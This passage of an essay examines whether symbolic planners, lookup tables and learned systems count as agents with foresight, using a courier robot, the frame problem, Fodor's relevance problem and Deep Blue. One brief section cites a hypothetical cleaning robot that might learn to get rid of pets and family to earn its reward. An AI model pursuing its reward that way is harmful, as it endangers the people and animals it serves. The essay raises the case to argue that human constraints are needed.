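Now the engineer wants the robots to take a parcel from room A to room B. She changes the planner's goal from "parcel in A" to "parcel in B", and it computes a new plan: open the door, pick up the parcel, go to B and put it down. The other two robots stand still, because the parcel is already in A. Ten of the 12 entries in the table are now wrong. The other two, for a robot holding the parcel at a closed door, are still right because the robot has to put the parcel down in either case. The engineer has to rewrite the table and retrain the trained robot with points for deliveries to room B.

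She could have prepared both robots for the change. A table with 24 entries would cover both goals, and she could have trained the third robot on both, with the current goal as one of its inputs. But with ten parcels, each of which might need to go in A, in B or in either room, a table covering every goal would need about 1.45 billion entries. A trained network might generalise to new goals, depending on its training. The planner can use the same four action descriptions for every goal.

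So the only robot that adapts without rewriting or retraining is the one that has neither learned anything nor been given the answers. If learning is required to ensure that an agent is flexible, the requirement excludes the most flexible robot. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) instead distinguishes systems with a fixed policy from systems that generate a policy from their goals, observations, memory and abilities. On that definition, a program that uses fixed rules to keep a group of servers in a specified state is not an agent. The planner does generate its courses of action, and the definition doesn't require it to have learned how.

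### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block uses an enormous table to argue that behaviour alone cannot make something intelligent. He is arguing against a view based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block first improves the view so that it doesn't depend on how easily judges are fooled, defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might type.

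Block then imagines a machine whose programmers have written down every sensible conversation of a certain length, such as an hour. After each message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and types the next line. It would have a sensible reply to anything, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence of its own. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. That processing doesn't have to be like ours, and he would count Martians with a very different psychology as intelligent.

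This argument favours the planner over the table robot, but it does not favour the trained robot. If that robot stores its preferred actions as a list, it too just looks up what to do, although it compiled the list itself. On Butlin's account, by contrast, the trained robot is an agent and the other two are not.

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), a reply to Block, Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. Ben-Yami compares the machine to a man who woos someone by reciting poetry that another man whispers to him. The comparison suggests that the problem with the machine is that somebody else has already supplied its answers. The same is true of the table robot, but nobody supplied the planner's plans.

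### Dennett's challenge

In 1991 Dennett asked why learning, rather than evolution or design, had to establish the connections that Dretske thought agency required. One answer, based on Dretske's theory, is that only a learner has internal states that control its behaviour because of what they have indicated to that individual. In the scarlet gilia the connection comes from inherited genes, and in the table robot it comes from the engineer's knowledge of doors.

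The answer is less convincing for the planner, because nobody connected "door closed" directly to opening the door. The planner makes that connection only when its goal and action descriptions imply that opening the door would help. Unlike the plant's response, the planner's behaviour depends on consequences, but on those described in its model, so it would keep trying to open a jammed door. A learner's behaviour depends instead on consequences that have occurred.

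Butlin offers a partial defence of the learning requirement by appealing to the value of independence from a designer's knowledge. Butlin says that "Planners have little autonomy." Nobody wrote the courier's plans, so in that sense they are its own, but the engineer supplied its model, vocabulary and goal.

Learners are only partly independent too. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, describes a robot rewarded for keeping a kitchen clean, which might learn to get rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. Glukhov argues that a person has to impose constraints to prevent this, and may have to revise them when a new pet or child joins the household. People also design the sensors, since trial and error won't lead a self-driving car to invent a laser range-finder. The trained courier learned by itself how to get parcels through doors, but the engineer chose its camera, its available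 actions and what it was rewarded for.

The robot's independence stopped growing when the engineer switched its learning off. If she was wrong about doors, a robot that is still learning may discover the mistake, but this one cannot. So a requirement meant to protect the ability to correct a designer's mistakes should be that a system can still learn, not that it has learned in the past.

### Frozen networks, copies and Swampman

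Butlin starts from actions, which he defines by what caused them. On his view, a network gradually becomes an agent as learning comes to explain more of what it does, and it remains one after its developers freeze its weights. He prefers this to defining agents by their capacity to learn, though he sees some attraction in that definition. It would make a network an agent before training, when it was still choosing actions at random, but no longer one once its weights were frozen.

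Copies are harder to classify because Butlin states the learning requirement in two ways. Suppose the engineer copies the trained robot's weights into a thousand new robots, none of which has ever learned anything. Their outputs result from a process that includes learning, which is what Butlin requires in one place. But elsewhere he says that the system itself must have undergone the process, which the copies haven't. His footnote defining a system as a particular implementation also counts against them.

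He could include them by appealing to biological function, which he already relies on. A copy could inherit the functions of the weights its original learned, just as a newborn's heart inherits its function from earlier hearts. But the engineer also learned about doors through experience, and passed on what she learned by typing in action descriptions. To include the copies and exclude the planner, a defender of the learning requirement has to explain why copying learned weights passes on agency when writing down learned facts does not. One possible explanation is that the weights are the dispositions that learning shaped, whereas the descriptions only record what somebody learned. That is a real difference, but the thousand robots have no more experience of doors than the planner.

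Davidson's Swampman is a replica of a human that forms by chance, so his abilities don't come from anybody's learning. In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) describes the dispute over whether his states are about things. Some philosophers find it obvious that they are, since he would talk, eat and laugh like anyone else. Others, including Dretske and Millikan, hold that such content depends on history.

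Lalor explains their reasoning with a heart attack. If a man's artery is blocked, something is wrong with him, because his heart is failing to do what hearts were selected for. If a replica of him appears at that moment, its heart wasn't selected for anything, so there is no standard it fails to meet. By the same argument, nothing makes the replica's beliefs true or false. Millikan and Karen Neander also hold that the replica couldn't acquire real beliefs by learning, because it lacks the evolved perceptual functions from which learning starts.

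Lalor proposes a compromise. Suppose a man starts to wave away a fly just as his replica appears and makes the same movement. If there is a fly near the replica too, it will guide the replica's hand, and the replica will follow it with his eyes. If there isn't, the replica will stop waving. Lalor argues that the states controlling the replica's hand may not be about a fly at first, but become so once he is tracking one. In Lalor's view, the history that gives a state its content can take place within a single act.

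If that is right, a courier that came together by chance might acquire some content during its first errand, since its camera reports help determine whether it continues with each step. This would not count as learning, because its rules would not change. Some defenders of the historical view reply that their theory is about how representation works, and that intuitions about such an improbable case are poor evidence against it. This reply doesn't help them with copied networks, because anybody can make one.

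### A causal test of agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that doesn't require the system to have learned. Roughly, agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that learned its customers had become more sensitive to price would probably set a different price.

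In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The ground is icy, so it ends up where it intended with a probability of only 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. The chance of getting the cheese by choosing right is therefore:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left gives only 0.30. If an experimenter reduces the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two results change places. A mouse that becomes aware of the change, perhaps through repeated trials, and now chooses left passes the test.

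Suppose somebody replaces the courier robots' door handle with a button that a robot can press while holding a parcel. A robot stuck in room B with the parcel can now open the door, go to A and put the parcel down, instead of putting it down first and picking it up again. This saves two steps and changes the best action in only one of the 12 situations.

The table robot and the frozen trained robot keep putting the parcel down. So does the planner if nobody updates its model. But if the engineer deletes "hand empty" from the preconditions for opening the door, the planner will press the button straight away. The table lists the verdict for each system under Kenton and colleagues' definition. The thermostat is their own example, and they discuss frozen policies in general terms.

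| System | Adapts by itself? | Adapts together with what made it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, when the heater starts to cool | No | Yes, if its designers know |
| Table robot | No | Yes, if the engineer knows |
| Frozen trained robot | No | Yes, through retraining |
| Planner, model updated | Yes | Yes |
| Planner, model not updated | No | Yes, if the engineer knows |

The test requires the system to be aware of the change, so the last row doesn't show that the planner fails. A person who hadn't heard about the button might also put the parcel down. Whether the planner passes depends on whether editing the model informs the planner or rebuilds it.

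The engineer informs the planner by recording a fact about the door, and the planner works out what to do about it, whatever the current goal is. A critic could say that changing the relevant entry in the table robot equally "informs" it, but to do that the engineer has to work out the right action herself. Informing the planner is much more like telling a person about the button. Still, a person might discover the button by leaning on it, whereas the planner will never try to open a door with its hand full, because its model rules this out.

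*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) identifies a related weakness in the test. Kenton and colleagues distinguish ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from "mechanism" variables, which determine how ordinary variables depend on one another. Because they don't define what makes a variable a mechanism, essentially the same causal model can be written in two ways, and their procedure finds an agent in only one of them. Whether the planner counts as an agent similarly depends on whether its action descriptions are treated as information about the world or as part of its design.

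Kenton and colleagues disagree with Butlin about frozen networks. They count the training process as an agent but say that the policy it produces generally is not, because it won't adapt when its actions begin to have different effects. There are exceptions, since some frozen networks can take in a description of a change. If a language model controlled the courier and changed its plan after reading a message about the button, it would meet their criterion for that change even though its weights stayed the same.

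### The digger wasp

The digger wasp Sphex is a favourite example of an unlearned routine that only looks intelligent. In Dean Wooldridge's 1963 version of the story, the wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to check, and comes out to drag the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. On one occasion she did this forty times. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless behaviour.

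*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to experiments by the French naturalist Henri Fabre. Wasps in one colony repeated the routine for as long as he had the patience to continue, but wasps in another colony of the same species dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. The Peckhams found that an American Sphex stopped checking after they had moved her prey several times. Wooldridge left out their finding, although his likely source reported it immediately after the story.

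So the evidence doesn't show that innate routines are always rigid. It also doesn't show why some wasps changed their behaviour. They may have learned something or have an innate limit on how often they repeat a check.

All three couriers would do worse than the wasps in Fabre's second colony. Suppose a prankster shuts the door every time the robot picks up the parcel in room B. The robot puts the parcel down, opens the door, picks the parcel up, finds the door closed, and starts again. The planner is flexible about goals, but nothing in its model links picking up a parcel with a door closing. The trained robot would get stuck in the same loop, even though it learned its routine. The engineer could add a rule to call for help after three failures, which would get the robot out of the loop without it learning anything.

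### Goals that somebody else sets

Another objection to counting the planner as an agent is that it deliberates only after somebody has given it a problem. Ferreira (2026) makes this criticism of early symbolic AI in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI. According to Ferreira, researchers tended to treat agency as choosing actions for a task already settled, and neglected the earlier decision about whether anything needed doing.

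Ferreira's example is a personal assistant that receives a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. It has to decide which to raise, when, and whether to stay silent for now. If the family messages said that a child was on the way to hospital, they should come before the warning. An assistant could understand every message and still interrupt at the wrong moment. Even a lasting intention of the kind Bratman describes doesn't settle when to act on it.

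The courier makes no decisions like these about its errands. It sets subgoals, such as getting the door open, but only as means to the goal it was given. If the engineer gave it the standing goal that no parcel should stay in the storeroom overnight, and rules for ranking this goal against other tasks, it would start some errands without a request. She would have chosen that goal, just as she chose what earned the trained robot its points. Ferreira allows even an autonomous agent to have goals that first came from outside.

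## Whether a fixed set of axioms can anticipate an open world

The courier robot let the cat out of the storeroom because its axioms didn't cover cats. The engineer could quickly add what was missing, but critics of logic-based AI think she would never finish making such corrections, and some think logic itself prevents a program from anticipating what its author left out. They cite the difficulty of stating what an action leaves unchanged, the unlimited range of facts that might matter, the time that planning can take, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Some of these limits affect only lookahead within a stored model, while others affect open-world foresight, which has to go beyond what the model's author wrote down.

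### Stating what stays the same

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the frame problem in 1969 while developing the situation calculus. A planner that reasons by proof, like Green's, needs a separate "frame axiom" for every kind of fact that each action leaves unchanged.

In Green's format, the original courier would need 13 of these. Suppose the engineer adds a fifth action, closing the door, and five more kinds of fact: the colour of the door, the weight of the parcel, whether the light is on, where the printer stands and whether it is switched on. Five actions and ten kinds of fact make 50 pairs to consider.

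| Action | Kinds of fact it changes | Frame axioms needed |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | Door, temperature | 8 |
| Close the door | Door | 9 |
| Go to another room | Robot's position | 9 |
| Pick up the parcel | Parcel's position, hand | 8 |
| Put down the parcel | Parcel's position, hand | 8 |
| **Total** | **8 pairs** | **42** |

Since most actions leave most kinds of fact unchanged, the number of frame axioms is close to the number of actions multiplied by the number of kinds of fact. With 50 actions and 100 kinds of fact, there would be close to 5,000 frame axioms.

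The courier's planner needs no frame axioms because it uses the STRIPS assumption that any fact not on an action's add or delete list stays as it was. Drew McDermott called this the "sleeping dog" strategy. The assumption is part of how the program updates its memory, not an axiom, so a theorem prover like Green's cannot use it in a proof.

### Default reasoning and the Yale shooting problem

Logicians wanted a single general rule that an action does not change a fact unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic cannot express a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions, because a new premise never removes an old conclusion. If the axioms imply that an object keeps its colour when somebody moves it, they will still imply this after an engineer adds the premise that the object landed in a pot of paint.

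Researchers developed logics in which new information can overturn a conclusion, as it can in Pollock's OSCAR. A program using McCarthy's circumscription assumes as few exceptions to its general rules as the facts allow.

In 1987 Steve Hanks and McDermott published a simple story in which this goes wrong, the Yale shooting problem. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man called Fred. The axioms state that firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him, and that facts normally persist. People expect the gun to stay loaded during the wait and Fred to die. That story contains one exception to the rule that facts persist, since Fred stops being alive. But a story in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives also contains just one exception, so the program has no reason to prefer either and cannot conclude that Fred dies.

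The courier could have the same trouble with its door. Suppose it opens the door, waits and drives forward. Either the door stays open and the courier's position changes, or the door shuts by itself during the wait and the courier's position stays the same.

One repair is to prefer the story in which changes happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer about Fred but the wrong one about a car that its owner parks in the morning and finds missing in the evening. The program would conclude that the car disappeared just before the owner came back, although it could have disappeared at any time that day.

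### An axiom for the courier's door

Raymond Reiter published a simpler solution in 1991. For each kind of fact, the engineer lists every action that can make it true and every action that can make it false, and combines the two lists in a *successor-state axiom*. If do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s, the axiom for the door is:

DoorOpen(do(a, s)) ↔ a = open ∨ (DoorOpen(s) ∧ a ≠ close)

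The door is open after an action if and only if the action opened it, or it was already open and the action did not close it.

Suppose the planner needs to know whether the door will be open after the robot has opened it, gone to room B and picked up the parcel. The planner works backwards from the last step. Neither picking up the parcel nor going to room B affects the door, so it is still open, as it was when the robot opened it. The planner needs no frame axioms, and with one successor-state axiom for each kind of fact, the engineer writes ten axioms instead of 42. She must also state that the five actions are all different. The method solves the Yale shooting problem too, because waiting isn't on the list of actions that unload a gun.

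In *The Frame Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan concludes that the technical frame problem is more or less solved, although researchers have had to extend the solutions to cover simultaneous actions, continuous change and indirect effects. The technical problem therefore gives little reason to doubt that a deductive system can look ahead.

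The "if and only if" in the axioms limits foresight in an open world, because it assumes that the engineer has listed everything that can open or close the door. If an unlisted draught shuts it, the camera's report contradicts the axioms. The planner can compute in advance a response to a draught only if the engineer has thought to add it as an event that the robot doesn't control.

### Unlisted conditions and unlisted effects

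*ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025), a paper about how language models reason about actions, distinguishes the frame problem from two related problems that concern what the engineer leaves out.

| Problem | What is hard to list | Example for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Frame problem | What an action leaves unchanged | Opening the door doesn't move the parcel |
| Qualification problem | The conditions an action needs | The door won't open if somebody is leaning on it |
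| Ramification problem | An action's indirect effects | An envelope lying on the parcel moves with it |

The engineer listed two preconditions for opening the door, but the door must also not be locked, jammed, nailed shut or freshly painted, and nobody could complete that list. The usual approach is to have the program assume that an action will work unless it has information to the contrary, and check the result afterwards. The robot can then act without a complete list, but it cannot anticipate an obstacle that none of its sentences describe. When such an obstacle blocks the door, the robot detects only that the door is still closed after it has tried to open it.

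The engineer can handle indirect effects with general rules, such as that anything lying on an object moves with it. One rule covers envelopes, cups and keys, including combinations she never thought of. But the rules must capture the direction of cause and effect. Suppose she writes "if the door is open, room A is cold" and adds an action, switching on a heater, that makes room A warm. Her rule logically implies that if room A isn't cold, the door isn't open, so a program that simply restored consistency could conclude that switching on the heater shuts the door. Researchers therefore replaced such rules with causal ones that run only from the door to the temperature.

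Both problems limit open-world foresight, but neither shows that deduction is at fault. If the engineer enters the facts that there is a cat in the storeroom and that cats tend to leave through open doors, the planner can deduce that the cat may escape. Without that information, it fails to foresee the escape, just as a person who had never heard of cats would.

In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett thinks it unrealistic to hope for a small set of axioms that implies everything else an agent needs to know. People keep learning things from experience that don't follow from what they already knew. For example, a person making a midnight snack relies on knowing that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives and that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle. The Cyc project set out to type in millions of such facts.

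Dennett does not object to programmers typing in what an agent needs to know. If God could make Adam as an adult who already knew how to make a snack, programmers could in principle install knowledge that a person would have had to learn, although Dennett adds that this may be a dangerous short cut. He also thinks the distinction between innate and learned knowledge matters less than one might expect. For him, the harder problem is storing the knowledge in a form the agent can use in time.

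### Dennett's three robots

Dennett illustrates this with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this, but it hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, but the bomb explodes as R1D1 starts to prove something about how often the wheels will turn. A third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off while R2D1 is still outside the room, adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore.

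The courier resembles R1 when its planner searches only backwards from the goal, because it never computes that the office will get cold. When it runs the plan forwards, it computes every listed effect, as R1D1 tries to do. This takes almost no time in a world with five kinds of fact. The courier avoids R1D1's problem because the engineer has already decided what is relevant and left everything else out.

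Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the wider frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how a nonmagical system can be sensitive to what is relevant in its context. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the philosophers' objections "merely superficially related" to the original problem. Solving either problem leaves the other unsolved. With Reiter's axioms, R1D1 could efficiently prove that the walls would keep their colour, but the proof would still be irrelevant to its task.

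### Fodor, Dreyfus and the search for what matters

Fodor argues that no one can specify in advance which beliefs will bear on a question. A discovery in one scientific field sometimes undermines a theory in another, and he thinks everyday reasoning works the same way. For example, the date is irrelevant to opening a door unless a fire drill is scheduled for that day. So a program that considers only a fixed selection of its beliefs will sometimes miss one that matters, and a program that considers all of them will never finish. Fodor calls this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

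He also questions the assumption that most things stay the same when somebody acts. He calls every particle in the universe a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so flicking one switch changes a property of every particle. Shanahan replies that a logical program can represent this change in one short rule, so fridgeons cause no difficulty for the logic. But the example shows that the assumption depends on a sensible choice of vocabulary, and the courier's engineer chose its vocabulary.

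In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shanahan also considers whether a program could search a huge store of beliefs quickly. A search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" among billions in a fraction of a second, so a process can have access to everything and still be fast. He grants that this doesn't answer Fodor, because somebody had to choose those two words. The courier could look up all its beliefs about cats just as quickly, but something would first have to select cats as the topic.

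Shanahan and Bernard Baars propose a design for that step in which many specialised processes work in parallel, and each responds when something in a shared workspace concerns it. The results go back into the workspace, where the other processes can use them. The courier might have a process that responds to animals, and "door open" would activate it if there was a cat nearby. No central program would have to search the whole list of beliefs. But somebody, or some form of learning, would still have to supply the animal process and make it respond to the right things.

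Another reply is that people also overlook things. A beginner at chess knows all the rules and still misses some of their consequences, so an agent can be rational without considering everything relevant. Fodor accepts that people have limits but says this doesn't explain how they choose what to consider as well as they do. That objection is fair if the aim is to explain human thinking. If the question is only whether the courier has foresight, its failures don't rule that out any more than a beginner's do, although it fails far more often outside its two rooms.

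Dreyfus argues that rules for relevance lead to a regress. What matters about taking a cup from a cupboard depends on whether the job is to make tea or to clean the cupboard. A program would need a rule for recognising which job it is doing. That rule would refer to features that matter only in some wider context, which the program would need another rule to recognise, and so on.

In a working program, though, the regress stops. The courier's processor matches "door closed" with a precondition by comparing the characters, without consulting another rule. Dreyfus is right that something other than another stored rule has to apply the rules, but a built-in mechanism can do it. His argument works better as a criticism of where the regress stops. If the engineer's highest-level rule only distinguishes tea-making from cleaning, the robot has no way to notice that the kitchen is on fire and that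 neither job matters. Classical AI researchers can add a rule for fires, but Dreyfus can then name another emergency that the rules don't cover. The argument gives good reason to expect gaps in any set of rules, but it doesn't prove that they must be larger than the gaps in a person's knowledge.

### How hard planning can be

Even when the engineer has listed everything relevant, the planner may not find a plan in time. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists in propositional STRIPS, where a state is a list of true-or-false facts, is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

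With n facts there are 2ⁿ possible states. If a plan exists, there is one with fewer than 2ⁿ steps, since a plan never needs to return to the same state. To find out whether the goal is reachable, a program can try every state as a possible halfway point and check whether the robot can get from the start to that state, and from there to the goal, each in at most half the steps. It splits each half in the same way until only single actions remain. It needs to store only one halfway state for each level of splitting. For 100 facts, that is about 100 states of 100 true-or-false values each, or 10,000 values. These fit easily in any computer's memory, but the search could take longer than the age of the universe.

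Nobody knows a method that is fast for every problem of this kind, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one. But Bylander's result is about the worst case. The courier's world with ten rooms, five parcels and every door open has 1.5 million reachable states, yet a planner can tidy it up without clever search. It can move one parcel at a time by going to it, picking it up, going to the right room and putting it down, which takes at most 20 steps in total. Some kinds of problem are always easy to decide, such as those where no action makes a fact false and every precondition requires a fact to be true. The program can then keep adding the facts it can achieve until it reaches the goal or finds nothing new.

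The complexity result also applies to any method of solving the problem, so a person or a neural network would have no general shortcut for the hardest cases either. Complexity limits how far and how reliably any agent can look ahead, so it is a poor reason to deny foresight to deductive systems in particular.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose in two books around 1990, argued that logic limits machines in a way that it doesn't limit people. They started from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent set of axioms that a program could list and that includes enough arithmetic, a sentence G that is true if and only if the axioms don't prove it. If the axioms proved G, they would also prove that G has a proof, and so would be inconsistent. Since they are consistent,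 they can't prove G, so G is true.

Lucas's argument goes roughly like this:

1. A machine that reasons is equivalent to a set of axioms and rules.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a true sentence, G, that it cannot prove.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician is not equivalent to that machine.
5. The same holds for every machine, so the human mind is not a machine.

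Most logicians and philosophers reject step 3. The mathematician can see that G is true *if* the axioms are consistent, but the machine can usually prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that the axioms are consistent, and with a complicated system she may have no way of knowing. Gottlob Frege, one of the best logicians of his time, trusted his axioms until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, but this doesn't show that they could ever know that all their corrected reasoning was consistent.

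Other critics point out that people may be inconsistent, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to them. Paul Benacerraf argued that people might be machines without being able to find out which machines they are. Lucas also seems to have a blind spot of his own, since he cannot consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", although everyone else can see that it is true.

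Even if Lucas and Penrose were right about mathematics, their argument would imply little about planning. The theorem applies to systems that can express general statements about all whole numbers. The courier's planner deals with a finite number of facts, so it can always determine whether a plan exists by checking every reachable state. If the engineer gave it full arithmetic, it would be unable to prove some truths about numbers, but this would not delay any deliveries. The argument would also apply to a neural network running on a computer, so it cannot show that learned systems have an advantage.

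### Whether learned systems solve the relevance problem

If the engineer asked a language model what might happen when a robot opens the door of a room with a cat in it, the answer would very probably include that the cat could get out. She wouldn't have to write a rule about cats, because the model trained on text in which many people had written about cats and doors.

Part of the explanation is attention, a mechanism central to the transformer, the usual design for language models. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how attention updates the representation of each word by combining information from the others, weighted by their relevance in context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can connect "it" with "class". This partly answers Fodor and Dreyfus, because the weights result from training, and a word anywhere in the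 text can affect how the model represents another without a stored rule that specifies in advance which words matter.

But a model that is good at picking out relevant information in familiar situations may not be good at it in unfamiliar ones. Millière and Buckner describe the sceptical view that language models succeed mostly on cases similar to their training examples and become unreliable on less similar ones. Small changes in a task's wording can make performance collapse. They also warn that training a model to predict words doesn't show that predicting words is all it can do.

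Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tested whether models could pick out relevant facts. Each model received ten facts about a city, such as that a building might collapse and that mimosa was in bloom, and had to identify which ones affected the route to a library. It then had to adjust the route when a path closed and the user also wanted to visit a museum. Several commercial models consistently scored well, though Oka designed the scoring scheme herself. The test is also much easier than Fodor's problem because it supplies a list of ten candidates, while Fodor's problem is how an agent finds the relevant facts among everything it knows.

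*Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) proposes that systems could learn what is relevant, and what their actions require, from feedback as they interact with an environment. A robot that learned this way would stop colliding with the same obstacle. But if it had to learn about the cat by trial and error, it would find out only after the cat had escaped. To foresee the first escape, it would need to generalise from similar cases.

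Learned systems also make mistakes that the courier's planner cannot make. Wu and Liu gave language models a description of a situation and a sequence of up to 19 actions, and asked what was true afterwards. The models sometimes changed facts about objects that an action hadn't touched, missed indirect effects, such as that taking away the top block leaves the one underneath clear, or invented preconditions that weren't in the instructions. The courier avoids the first kind of mistake because the STRIPS assumption is built into its program.

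Wu and Liu tried to reduce these errors by having the model work out the complete state after each action before going on to the next. In a test about trucks and crates, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy at tracking the state from 74 to 95 per cent. In another, about visiting locations, it lowered accuracy from 80 to 53 per cent, perhaps because the descriptions were so long. The models in these tests date from 2024, so the percentages don't show how well current models would do.

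A transformer's structure can also make it hard to keep track of a changing world. According to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), information in these networks flows only from earlier layers to later ones. If the network computes each new state from the previous one, each state has to be in a later layer, and the network eventually runs out of layers. One remedy is to let the model write out intermediate results and read them again as input, which is close to what Wu and Liu did.

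*From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) presents a single-layer transformer that checks whether each action in a sequence is possible by finding, for every precondition, the most recent action that affected the relevant fact. Reiter's axiom lets the courier robot use the same shortcut to check whether the door is open. The shortcut works because opening the door always has the same effect. If the robot had a switch that opened a closed door and closed an open one, the last press alone wouldn't show whether the door was open.

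*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) compared language models' plans with formal models hidden from them. It used 50 tasks, ten of them impossible, each described in ordinary language. When a model had to write out a complete plan, the best configuration solved 78 per cent of the solvable tasks. When it had to act step by step and could inspect the situation at any time, the best result was 40 per cent. Acting step by step need not have been harder, since an agent could have made a complete plan from the description and then carried it out. But the agents acted far more often than they inspected the situation, and most failures came from attempting an action whose preconditions did not hold.

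The four models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised that a task was impossible in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. The courier's planner can recognise an impossible task by running out of new states to try. But in *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), an agent based on OpenAI's o3 recognised every impossible task in a world of stacked blocks, and solved between 60 and 80 per cent of the others. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that success depended more on the model than on the prompting, and one of their models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was already old by 2026.

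The evidence suggests that learned systems run into the relevance problem less often, but not that they have solved it. They draw on far more information than an engineer could type in, and they can respond to things their developers never considered. Yet nobody has a general account of when they will pick out the right facts. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that every framework in cognitive science, including active inference, has so far failed to explain how agents do this. Some supporters of active inference have presented it as a theory of all cognition. The lack of an explanation doesn't show that an agent lacks the ability, since people could pick out relevant facts long before anyone asked how they did it.

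Some researchers combine the two approaches by having a language model write the description of a problem and a symbolic program do the reasoning. A language model's output could alert the courier's engineer that she had forgotten the cat, and the planner could then account for it in every later step. But the language model may get the description wrong. Wu and Liu report that a person had to step in with one such system, LLM+AL, because the model sometimes failed repeatedly to translate a problem accurately.

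## What symbolic planners have achieved

In 1997 Deep Blue, a program that looked ahead using hand-written knowledge, beat the world chess champion. Two years later Remote Agent, another such program, ran a spacecraft. Both worked on problems that people had carefully limited. Cyc, a project to write down common sense as axioms, had no such limits, so it is the most direct test of whether hand-coding can produce open-world foresight.

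### Deep Blue

The rules of chess are a complete model of the game, so a program that stores them can compute exactly what each move makes possible. IBM's Deep Blue did this with 480 special-purpose chips, and during its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov it examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second. In three minutes it could search about 12 half-moves deep (a half-move is one player's turn), and it followed forcing lines, such as series of checks, much further.

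Deep Blue's search rarely reached the end of the game, so the program also needed an evaluation function, a formula that scored the positions where the search stopped. The function weighted about 8,000 features, such as a rook on an open file or a king with few pawns in front of it. The program chose the move that led to the best score, assuming Kasparov always made his best reply.

Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996. Its engineers doubled the number of chips for the rematch, but they thought the search was already good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation function. They set nearly all the weights by hand, though Deep Blue also learned a little before the match through automatic methods. One helped the engineers find features whose exact weight hardly mattered, and another adjusted some of the king-safety weights by comparing the program's choices with moves grandmasters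 had played. Grandmasters also supplied many of its opening moves.

Deep Blue won the rematch by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov resigned the second game, though analysts later concluded that he could probably have drawn by repeated checks. Deep Blue had allowed this, presumably because the draw lay beyond the point where its search stopped. Its lookahead was exact up to that point, but after it the program relied on its engineers' judgement. For example, it gave an exposed king a low score because exposed kings tend to get into trouble. Such a score is foresight only in the weakest sense, since it reflects what is likely to happen without describing it.

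### Remote Agent

Ground controllers usually operate a spacecraft by sending it a detailed list of timed commands, but for a few days in May 1999, NASA's Deep Space 1 received goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the program that turned these goals into commands. One goal was to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours, and another was to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit. The planner derived from its model that the second goal required pictures of asteroids, and that taking them required the camera to be on and the spacecraft to turn to point it.

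The engineers modelled only the equipment and faults that mattered for the experiment. A switch, for instance, had seven possible modes: on, off, popped on, popped off, stuck on, stuck off and unknown. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared the commands sent to the equipment with the sensor readings and ruled out any combination of modes that didn't fit. The "unknown" mode let Livingstone register a fault that nobody had described, but it could derive no predictions from that mode.

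The team tested the system with simulated failures:

| Simulated failure | Remote Agent's response |
|---|---|
| The camera won't switch off | Try again several times, then make a new plan with the camera left on |
| An electronics unit stops communicating | Reset the unit |
| A sensor gives a false reading | Blame the sensor, not the device it monitors |
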